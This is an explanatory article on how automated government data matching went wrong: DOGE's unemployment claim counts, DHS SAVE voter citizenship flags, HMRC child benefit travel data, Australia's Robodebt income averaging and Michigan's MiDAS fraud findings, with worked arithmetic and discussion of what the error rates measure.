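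Most of these records probably represent fraud. GAO estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment programmes during the pandemic, hundreds of times DOGE's total. DOGE probably erred by presenting fraud that states had already caught as a new discovery, and by reading a marker, such as a birth year of 2040, as the claimant's real age. John Pallasch, who ran the department's employment office in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Law that DOGE had ignored the expertise of career staff and that people doing this work cannot be both fast and right.

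### Old citizenship data and US voter rolls

An outdated field was correct when it was recorded but no longer is. SSA records citizenship when it issues a Social Security number, and many immigrants get a number years before they become citizens. If nobody updates the entry, the file still lists a naturalised citizen as a non-citizen. The opposite error is much rarer because few Americans give up their citizenship, so a "citizen" entry is more reliable than a "non-citizen" entry.

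In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began using this field to check voters. Its Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, had mainly checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In March, Trump ordered the department to give states free access to federal citizenship data. Staff added SSA's records so states could search for voters in bulk by Social Security number. An official later said with pride that they had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026).

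SAVE checks SSA's citizenship entry first. If the entry lists a voter as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases, but it cannot always match one person's records across them. The department's own immigration files have the most accurate information, but SAVE needs an immigration number to search them, and voters do not give one when they register. DHS gained access to passport data only after the first states had run their searches, and some voters whom SAVE had flagged then came up as citizens.

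Local officials soon found mistakes. In Boone County, Missouri, a member of the clerk's staff had registered the second person on the list at that person's naturalisation ceremony. The table gives some of the results The Texas Tribune collected.

| County | Voters flagged | Later cleared | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | State sent a revised list |
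| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | State sent a revised list |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | County checked driver's licence records |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | Voters proved their citizenship |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | County checked its list |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | County checked its list |

The Texas counts of false positives are minimums. Clerks could count one only after they found proof of citizenship or the voter sent it, and many people do not answer official letters. Denton County's elections administrator removed flagged voters who missed the deadline and feared that some were eligible. Across the 97 counties that gave The Texas Tribune their data, just over 5 percent of flagged voters had proved to be citizens by early 2026.

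A later study found a much higher share. Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, describes a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which found that SAVE had flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked and that 22 percent of those flagged were citizens. That is 180 flags per million voters, at least 40 of them wrong. The centre thought the true number of errors was probably higher.

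The same report found SAVE useful for confirming that people are citizens, which it can do for most voters. Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs it, also defended SAVE, telling reporters that if it cannot confirm a voter's citizenship, the state must decide what to do. But before anyone had confirmed the results, Missouri told its counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting. Broderick has also said the system refers flagged voters to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

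Even a correct flag may not point to fraud. Denton County found 14 flagged voters who had truthfully stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway.

In 2019 Texas announced that it had 95,000 potential non-citizens on its voter rolls, but many turned out to be naturalised citizens with outdated records. The state settled the lawsuit that followed (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Despite this experience, in 2025 it ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and sent counties a list of 2,724 names without first checking with the state's driver's licence agency, which often had a copy of a voter's passport or other proof of citizenship.

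The state asked for that check only later, and an official then told counties about "discrepancies" between the two sources, according to Votebeat's *Texas secretary of state raised concerns about the federal tool* (2026). In April 2026, Secretary of State Jane Nelson asked the federal government to make sure its data were accurate. She also warned that licence records can be out of date, so counties should use every source they have.

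A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 on privacy and voting-rights grounds. In July another judge ordered DHS to restore it for four states under an earlier settlement. Neither ruling stopped states from investigating voters they had already flagged.

### Missing return journeys and UK child benefit

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad normally loses the benefit after eight weeks, but many do not report the move. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost the programme £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending. It used travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find parents who had left.

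The Home Office matched airline data against HMRC's list of claimants and picked out people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The airline data record intended trips, so someone who cancels may still appear to have left. The data can also miss a return journey. If a parent flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the Irish border, the data would show a departure but no return, and the matching would treat the parent as still abroad.

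HMRC understood this when it ran a pilot in 2024, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that a parent was still working in Britain. This check removed 12 percent of the matches. Of all the matches they investigated, 54 percent proved ineligible, which is 61 percent of those left after the check. HMRC reported the 61 percent figure as the success rate of its enquiries. So even in the pilot, roughly four in ten of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them.

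HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and dropped the initial PAYE check. In a written answer recorded by UK Parliament (2025), the government said it had dropped the check to "streamline the process". HMRC later told the auditors that staffing was a key reason. It could not use experienced compliance staff as planned, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the family had lost its payments.

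Two other changes made things worse for families. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which gave it more chances to find a trip with no recorded return journey. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while other travellers got a six-page letter.

By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payments when it opened them. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes Eve Craven, who lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son. The National Audit Office estimated that 38 percent of cases were ineligible, while 59 percent were confirmed as eligible or removed because of PAYE records. If those shares hold for all the enquiries, HMRC wrongly stopped payments to about 14,000 claimants and correctly identified about 9,000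 who were ineligible.

HMRC gives a different reason for the lower success rate. During the rollout, it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Some ineligible claimants may have taken advantage of this, so the 14,000 figure could be somewhat too high. But checking PAYE records would have cleared many of the families before they received a letter.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, apologised and brought back a simpler PAYE check, which automatically restored some payments. It had settled 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. An internal review found that HMRC had put no single official in charge and had not formally assessed the risks of its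 changes.

The travel data were still valuable. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, though it had initially assumed £128 million for the year. When HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before suspending payments, restored the early PAYE check, added sea and rail crossings to the data and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It opened no more than 50 new cases a week at first. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* notes that a PAYE check still cannot clear parents who are self-employed or living on benefits.

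### How to find such errors early

A data dictionary explains what each field in a database means, where its values come from and when staff update them. An accurate one for SSA's citizenship field would have shown election officials that the entry may date from the day a person received a Social Security number. Several audits had already found that the field was often out of date. A dictionary for the travel data should likewise list the routes home that are missing.

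A data dictionary can be wrong or incomplete, so an auditor should also look at the values. A frequency count, which lists how often each value occurs, disproves the 1875 story in minutes. For the unemployment claims, DOGE could have counted exact birth dates by state. If thousands of claims in one state shared a few impossible dates, someone had probably entered them deliberately. HMRC could have counted its matches by place of residence to see whether Northern Ireland stood out.

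But counting records does not show what caused a pattern. Hantz noticed Michigan's strange figure when she compared the states, and she suspected fraud. The department's employment office learned about the altered birth dates by asking the state. The federal letter on pseudo claims does not mention the altered dates, so nobody could have found the explanation there. Similarly, county clerks in Missouri recognised people on their lists as neighbours and colleagues they knew to be citizens.

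Staff explanations also need checking. Michigan could have supported its 90 percent figure by listing its pseudo records and the date it had ruled each claim fraudulent. The inspector general could then have removed those records and investigated the rest.

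## Robodebt in Australia and the error in averaging income

Comparing two accurate databases can produce a false debt if they record income over different periods. Australia's tax office had records of people's annual earnings, while its benefits agency had records of what they declared for each fortnight they claimed. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts and demanded money back from people who had declared less.

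In this way it raised debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action. By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging.

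### From a tax record to a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, and the law tied each payment to that fortnight's income so that people got help when they earned little or nothing. The tax office mainly needs an annual total. Employers report each worker's pay for the financial year, which runs from July to June. They also give the dates of the job, but they may enter the whole year even if the job lasted only a few months.

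*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the department checked the earnings people had declared. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department sent the tax office the names, birth dates and addresses of people who had received a benefit during the year, and the tax office returned the pay their employers had reported. Software compared each person's total with the earnings declared to Centrelink and selected cases by the size of the difference and the time spent on benefits.

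A discrepancy could easily be innocent. Someone who worked from July to December and claimed a benefit from January had no reason to report the earlier job's payslips to Centrelink. The software could also mistake one job for two and count the pay twice if a person had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax office had the company's proper name.

The department then sent a letter that gave the person 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the person confirmed the figure, or answered neither the letter nor a reminder, the software averaged the annual pay, calculated a debt and sent a bill. If the person entered earnings for only some fortnights, the software spread the rest of the annual pay over the others. The department could then take money out of current benefits, seize a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

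A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct. He said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The software spread his pay over the whole period of his employment and calculated a debt of $3,777.43. Staff reduced the debt to zero after he gave them more detail about his earnings.

### The formula and what it does to uneven pay

Averaging consists of one division:

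assumed fortnightly income = pay reported by the employer ÷ fortnights in the period the employer gave

The software worked out the benefit due on this assumed income and compared it with what Centrelink had paid:

alleged debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (benefit paid − benefit due on the assumed income)

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. She earns nothing while she claims, so she is entitled to the full $500.

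Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, and averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. Her benefit at that income would be $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150), or $75. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525, although she owes nothing.

If the employer had reported that the job ended after 13 fortnights, averaging would have assigned $2,000 to each of those fortnights and nothing to the months on benefit, and there would have been no false debt.

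Averaging does not always inflate a debt. The table applies the same benefit rules to four invented people. The last three received the full $500 all year because they wrongly declared no earnings.

| Actual earnings | Fortnights on benefit | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | 13 | $0 | $5,525 |
| $600 every fortnight | 26 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
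| $400 and $800 in turn | 26 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| $600 in 13 fortnights, nothing in the others | 26 | $2,925 | $1,950 |

Averaging is accurate if pay is steady and the employer's dates are right. It also gives the right total if fortnightly pay varies but stays between $150 and $1,150, and the person is on benefit the whole time. Each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so the errors in high and low fortnights cancel out. The total is also right if pay never exceeds $150, because the benefit then stays at $500.

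Averaging helps the person who earned $600 in only half the fortnights, because it in effect lets them use the $150 allowance in fortnights when they earned nothing. Glenn noted that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others.

Cases where averaging did no harm were probably uncommon. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later Royal Commission and described his results in an article on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from less than 3 percent on youth payments to between 5 and 10 percent on parenting payments. More than 80 percent of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

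These shares leave out people whose pay varied but whose errors would have cancelled out. However, errors can cancel out only if someone stays on benefit for the whole period of the job, and most unemployed people and students claimed for only part of a year. In 2015–16, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and 325,000 stopped.

Deanna Amato, whose test case later forced the government to concede, had a year much like the invented woman's. She worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study on a student benefit. Averaging spread her income across all twelve months. In Michigan, the MiDAS system made a similar mistake with quarterly wages, called "income spreading".

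### What automation changed

Before Robodebt, data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and the department investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer contacted the recipient and, if the answer was inadequate, used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. The guidelines included a warning that the result could be wrong if someone had worked for only part of the year or had earned uneven amounts.

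For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times the earlier number. It could afford this because software sent the letters and recipients entered the data. The department also saved money by no longer asking employers for payslips, which left recipients to disprove the tax figure.

Many people could not produce the records they needed. The department went back to the 2010–11 financial year, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. A woman Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the full year. The business had since changed owners several times, and she could not get payslips or a certificate of when she left. She said staff told her that they could do nothing without these documents and that contacting the employer was her responsibility. Her debt of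 $5,874.53 was eventually reduced to zero.

Other people never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Until January 2017, the first letter did not give the compliance team's telephone number. The Royal Commission's report found that staff had deliberately left the number out to force people online (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

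The department also added a 10 percent "recovery fee" if a person did not respond, or responded without giving a personal reason for misstating their income. The law allowed this fee only when someone without a reasonable excuse had refused or failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly misstated their earnings. By charging the fee, the department treated people as at fault, often based on just an averaged income figure and an unanswered letter, though it did not formally accuse them of fraud. The department stopped adding the fee automatically in early 2017.

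The rules produced the error even without software. In the first year, from July 2015, staff worked through about 100,000 discrepancies by hand. Under the new rules, they stopped asking employers for payslips and averaged the tax figure themselves if a recipient did not reply. The online system, launched fully in September 2016, let the department send 20,000 letters a week.

The software followed fixed rules that people had written, and Glenn found that others could audit them. An AI auditing agent that joined the same two tables could easily divide the annual figure the same way, particularly if the schema did not show that one column covered a year and the other a fortnight. But billing people without payslips was a policy decision, and a better analyst would not have changed it.

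### The disputed 20 percent

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and critics said that Robodebt had a 20 percent error rate. This was the share of letter recipients who explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate. He thought it reasonable for an agency to ask about a discrepancy, and the old manual process had cleared a similar share of people, from 17 percent in 2007–08 to 25.5 percent in 2009–10.

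He was right about the name. A letter flagged a possible debt, and the 20 percent were people who received one and cleared themselves before the department raised a debt. The figure doesn't measure how many of the debts the department did raise were wrong. To find that error rate, someone would have had to sample those debts, obtain the payslips and recalculate each one.

The true rate could have been much higher than 20 percent, because people who never replied were counted in the 80 percent. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 percent of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figure, so at most about a fifth of the whole group gave a more accurate one. The Royal Commission found that by 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system.

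The comparison with the manual process was also less reassuring than Glenn suggested. The department used to check most unexplained discrepancies against payroll records before treating them as debts, whereas under the new process a discrepancy could become a debt because a letter had gone to the wrong address. The department had also always investigated the strongest cases first, so the ones left for the online system were weaker. Glenn noted in a footnote that more of them might turn out not to be debts. If weaker cases went through and the share cleared stayed the same, the new process may have been missing people whom the old one would have cleared.

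The 20 percent also excludes debts that were real but far too large. Glenn described complaints from six people whose debts totalled about $20,600 at first and about $1,700 after staff reassessed their earnings. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, so these cases cannot be used to estimate the missing error rate. Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and it had not.

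### Accurate on the information available

Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) when it made each decision. He reasoned that officials always have to decide on the best information they have and can decide again if they receive more. He had examined the software's rules and was satisfied that it would calculate a debt correctly if people entered their earnings properly.

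This shows that the arithmetic was right, but not that people owed the money, because an annual total contains almost no information about what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The invented woman could have earned her $26,000 at a steady $1,000 a fortnight, or she could equally have earned all of it while she was off benefit. The department could have had more information, but it had chosen not to ask employers.

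An in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2017 that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if someone had not provided better figures when given the chance. But the Royal Commission noted that the advice cited no legislation or case law. Averaging was not really a last resort either, because the department had stopped trying the alternatives. A failure to reply may justify another letter or a call to the employer, but it is not evidence of how much the person earned.

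Glenn's report contained much of the evidence against his own conclusion. He quoted the department's old warnings about averaging, described debts that had fallen sharply, and urged the department to test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied. But his recommendations mostly concerned clearer letters and better service, and he did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials later cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

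Officials had also misled the Ombudsman's office. Social Services first gave it the favourable 2017 advice without a 2014 opinion that had cast doubt on averaging. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, senior staff handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data, although the plan had always included that. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

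### The warnings before and after

Social Services' own lawyers had given the 2014 opinion when Human Services first proposed the scheme. They pointed out that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison about Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation.

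By early March that advice had disappeared. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was necessary, and promised that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission, which the government set up in 2022 under a former judge, Catherine Holmes, found it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much in a few weeks. New legislation would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits, and it would have met strong opposition.

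In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, allowed his colleagues to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct, but found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

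The expected savings had a weak basis too. Robodebt was to provide most of the $1.7 billion that a wider package of welfare measures would save over five years. Planners had counted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and assumed that they meant a great deal of unpaid debt. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the debt in the 20,000 or so cases they investigated for each year.

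After the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, also warned the responsible minister. It wrote in December 2016 that averaging was producing false debts and that some people first heard of a debt from a collector. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, refused to accept averaging as a basis for a debt.

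Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but neither appealed the rulings nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily find out that someone with the same kind of debt had won. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

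The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) said that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers defended it as a way of recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Holmes wrote that the evidence showed welfare fraud to be minuscule, and that ministers had given a different impression over the years. Her 57 recommendations included a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

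### The court cases and the cost

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Human Services recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which let it avoid a ruling. The department's lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about income averaging. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt unless further evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over the exact dates the employer had given.

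The second case was Amato's. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how the department raised a debt of $2,754, sent its letters to her old address, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. On 27 November it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, so no judge had to decide the point after a contested trial.

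In 2021, Murphy declared in the class action that a debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had assumed, solely by averaging tax data over a longer period, that the person had earned more than they reported. Averaging could therefore be lawful if other evidence supported the assumption, such as signs that the person's pay was steady, but a debt based on averaging alone was invalid even if the amount happened to be right.

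In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid. The $1.763 billion is therefore the total of invalid debts, and does not show how much of that money people had been entitled to keep. Some had certainly been overpaid. The class action included people who still had debts after staff recalculated them from payslips, and others whose debts had never involved averaging. About 202,000 of its 648,000 members got nothing from the first settlement for reasons like these.

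Murphy approved that settlement, worth $112 million including legal costs, in June 2021. He had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he leaned towards explaining it as what he called a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then revealed thousands of new documents. Two members of the class action sought to appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

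The parties reached a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the first settlement: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was stronger from 2017 onwards, but he did not have to decide whether it had occurred in order to approve the settlement. People from whom the government collected money on an invalid debt can generally choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment.

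The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative or partner died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to these debts had been documented. One mother told the court in 2021 that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she believed he did not owe.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for compensation and that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That figure is nearly equal to the sum of the invalid debts and the two settlements. If the estimate was made by adding these amounts, it overstates the cost, because the government had collected less than half of the debt it cancelled. It would also leave out what the department spent on running the scheme and on the extra staff it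 hired when the online system failed.

### Later errors in the same benefits system

In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another calculation that was unlawful at the time, income apportionment, which the benefits agency had used from at least 2003 until December 2020. Staff began with real payslips, but if a pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, they assumed the person had earned the same amount each day and divided the pay between the fortnights accordingly. The error in any fortnight was limited because staff divided only one payslip at a time, whereas Robodebt spread up to a year's pay.

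In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024 through an automated process that enforced their obligations to look for work. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments without anyone considering the person's circumstances.

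## Michigan's MiDAS, which treated lost files and silence as fraud

Unlike Robodebt, Michigan's software formally accused people of fraud. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It searched claims for discrepancies, recorded claimants as having lied, added penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit, and seized tax refunds and wages. Until August 2015, it could do all this without an official deciding the case.

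Agency staff later reversed most of the fraud findings. Some claimants had sent in papers that would have cleared them, but MiDAS could not find or read the papers. Others had not answered a questionnaire, in some cases because it went to an old address, and the agency's rules counted their silence as proof of intent to defraud.

### Records that MiDAS could not find or read

The agency had to convert its claims from a 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, describes internal reports and appeal decisions that suggest the conversion went badly. In May 2014 CSG Government Solutions, the consulting firm managing the project, reported that converted cases about earnings were hard to work on because the source documents were "often no longer available".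 By September, tasks from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload.

Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, truthfully told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013. Quitting usually disqualifies a person from unemployment benefits, and the agency turned him down. MiDAS came online less than two months later, and the agency then accused him of fraud. At his appeal in April 2014, the agency's representative confirmed that he had reported quitting and conceded that he had committed no fraud. Winston Wheaton, the administrative law judge who heard the case, blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system".

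MiDAS also had trouble with new documents. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in an archive called FileNet. MiDAS could not read anything scanned into that archive, so nobody processed the form, and the agency found that he had committed fraud. A judge reversed the finding in January 2015. CSG had warned in September 2014 that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS".

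Missing records also made it harder to appeal. Angelica Haney lost benefits because the agency had left out of its calculation the two dependants she had listed on her claim. When she appealed, the judge learned that nobody could find the agency's decision from June 2013 because it predated MiDAS. In another case, a supervisor took an appeal away from a judge and sent it back to the agency, which could not re-create its own decision for the hearing.

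Gregory Saltzman at first gained from a similar fault. He opened a new claim in October 2013 but did not register for work, as the rules required. MiDAS missed this during the switch from his old claim, and the agency paid him until February 2014. It then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. The judge in his case pointed out that failing to register could not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits, and called the agency's evidence almost laughable.

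The agency's leaders neither confirmed nor denied a conversion fault. A spokesman called it "a very technical question" and said officials were looking for an answer, but never supplied one. The appeal decisions are still good evidence that MiDAS lacked papers claimants had sent, because in several of them the agency's own representatives said so. The decisions cannot show how often this happened, because most people accused of fraud did not appeal and a judge deciding one case had no reason to examine the whole database. The newspaper suggested that lost data helped explain why MiDAS was wrong so often, but the agency's decision rules could have produced a very high error rate even with complete files.

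MiDAS followed fixed sequences of if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. A current AI agent with access to the archive could probably read Gazza's fax. But it could not recover a document the conversion had destroyed, and it might not be able to tell a form the agency lost from one a claimant never sent.

### How silence became intent

Judge David Lawson's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of the rules. FAST configured the software, and the agency supplied the logic trees. The table lists the rules alongside the case of Patti Jo Cahoo, who received benefits from January to June 2013.

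| Step | Rule | What happened to Cahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | An employer's information conflicts with the claim | Her former employer said she had quit |
| Questionnaire | 10 days to answer online, 14 on paper | MiDAS posted it to her online account in May 2014, after an examiner opened a case, and she did not answer |
| Finding | No answer means intentional misrepresentation | The agency found fraud in May 2015 |
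| Penalty | Two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size | $28,380, on top of $7,095 in benefits |
| Appeal | 30 days from the notice | She said she had not known about the finding |
| Collection | Tax refunds first, then wages | She filed for bankruptcy in 2016, and the agency opposed cancelling the debt |

Cahoo was partly responsible for missing the notices. She had chosen to receive them online, and she admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. But ignoring an email in 2014 is not evidence that she lied in 2013, and an employer and a worker can sincerely disagree about whether the worker quit. The agency explained in its notice why it thought she was ineligible, but gave no reason for believing she had intended to mislead anyone.

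People who did answer could also be found to have committed fraud. The questionnaire was multiple choice, and some answers triggered a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent. An older version of the questionnaire gave facts about the allegation and warned that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud, but the agency had removed both.

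An unanswered questionnaire is a missing value, because the agency does not know what the person would have said or whether the questions ever reached them. MiDAS filled this gap with the most damaging answer available. This was riskiest in old cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* (2018) summarises a complaint alleging that MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years. Many people it contacted had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their accounts.

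Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in Cahoo's lawsuit, had moved before the agency mailed her a questionnaire in November 2013. The post office returned several of the agency's later letters, which was direct evidence that she had not received them, but the agency did not check whether she knew about its findings. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016.

### Income spreading

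Michigan claimants reported their earnings for each week, while employers reported wages for a whole quarter. MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual pay. This "income spreading" could create a false debt and made a truthful report of no earnings look like a lie.

In Khadija Cole's case, the agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 and been overpaid $362 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. These alleged overpayments came to $4,706 over the 13 weeks, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824. Identical weekly wages for a whole quarter suggest that someone divided a total evenly across the weeks. But a fixed weekly salary would look the same, so only payroll records could show which explanation was right.

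It is unclear whether Cole was innocent. During her 2017 bankruptcy, she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud. Mendyk did the same, although she said in the lawsuit that she had only reported a wrong amount by mistake. People in bankruptcy have strong reasons to settle a disputed debt, so these admissions are weaker evidence than a finding after a hearing.

CSG had recommended income spreading, but only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings. Even with that limit, the method has the same weakness as Robodebt's "last resort" averaging. The US Labor Department later told Michigan it could not use averaged wages to establish that people had worked in weeks when they reported no earnings.

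The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff had reversed 6,872 fraud findings by May 2017, all in cases with some staff involvement. About 4,950 of these findings (72 percent) rested on averaged quarterly wages. Reviewers reversed them unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown, which many employers were reluctant to do. A reversal therefore meant only that the agency could not support its accusation, and some of these people may really have worked while claiming benefits.

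The rest of the breakdown offers little evidence that lost files caused most of the errors. In 15 percent of the reversals, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, the agency already had relevant information that had arrived after the decision. No category covers documents lost in the conversion. The agency published no similar breakdown for the cases MiDAS had decided alone, where missing files may have mattered more.

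### What the error rates measure

Reviewers examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, the figure that made the software notorious. The state's unemployment agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases in which employees had played some part. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

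| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software, reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by software, final figure | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final figure | 22,589 | 44% |

The last two rows cover October 2013 to August 2015 and presumably include the earlier reviews. Together they imply that staff reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. If the 40,195 include all of the original 22,427, the reversal rate for the other automated findings was about 74 percent. That is still very bad, but it means the 93 percent figure does not apply to everything the software decided.

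The agency seems to have had trouble counting the people and cases involved. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* put the number of fraud cases at 53,633. By May 2017, the agency was citing roughly 50,000. The August figures total 67,739, including 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

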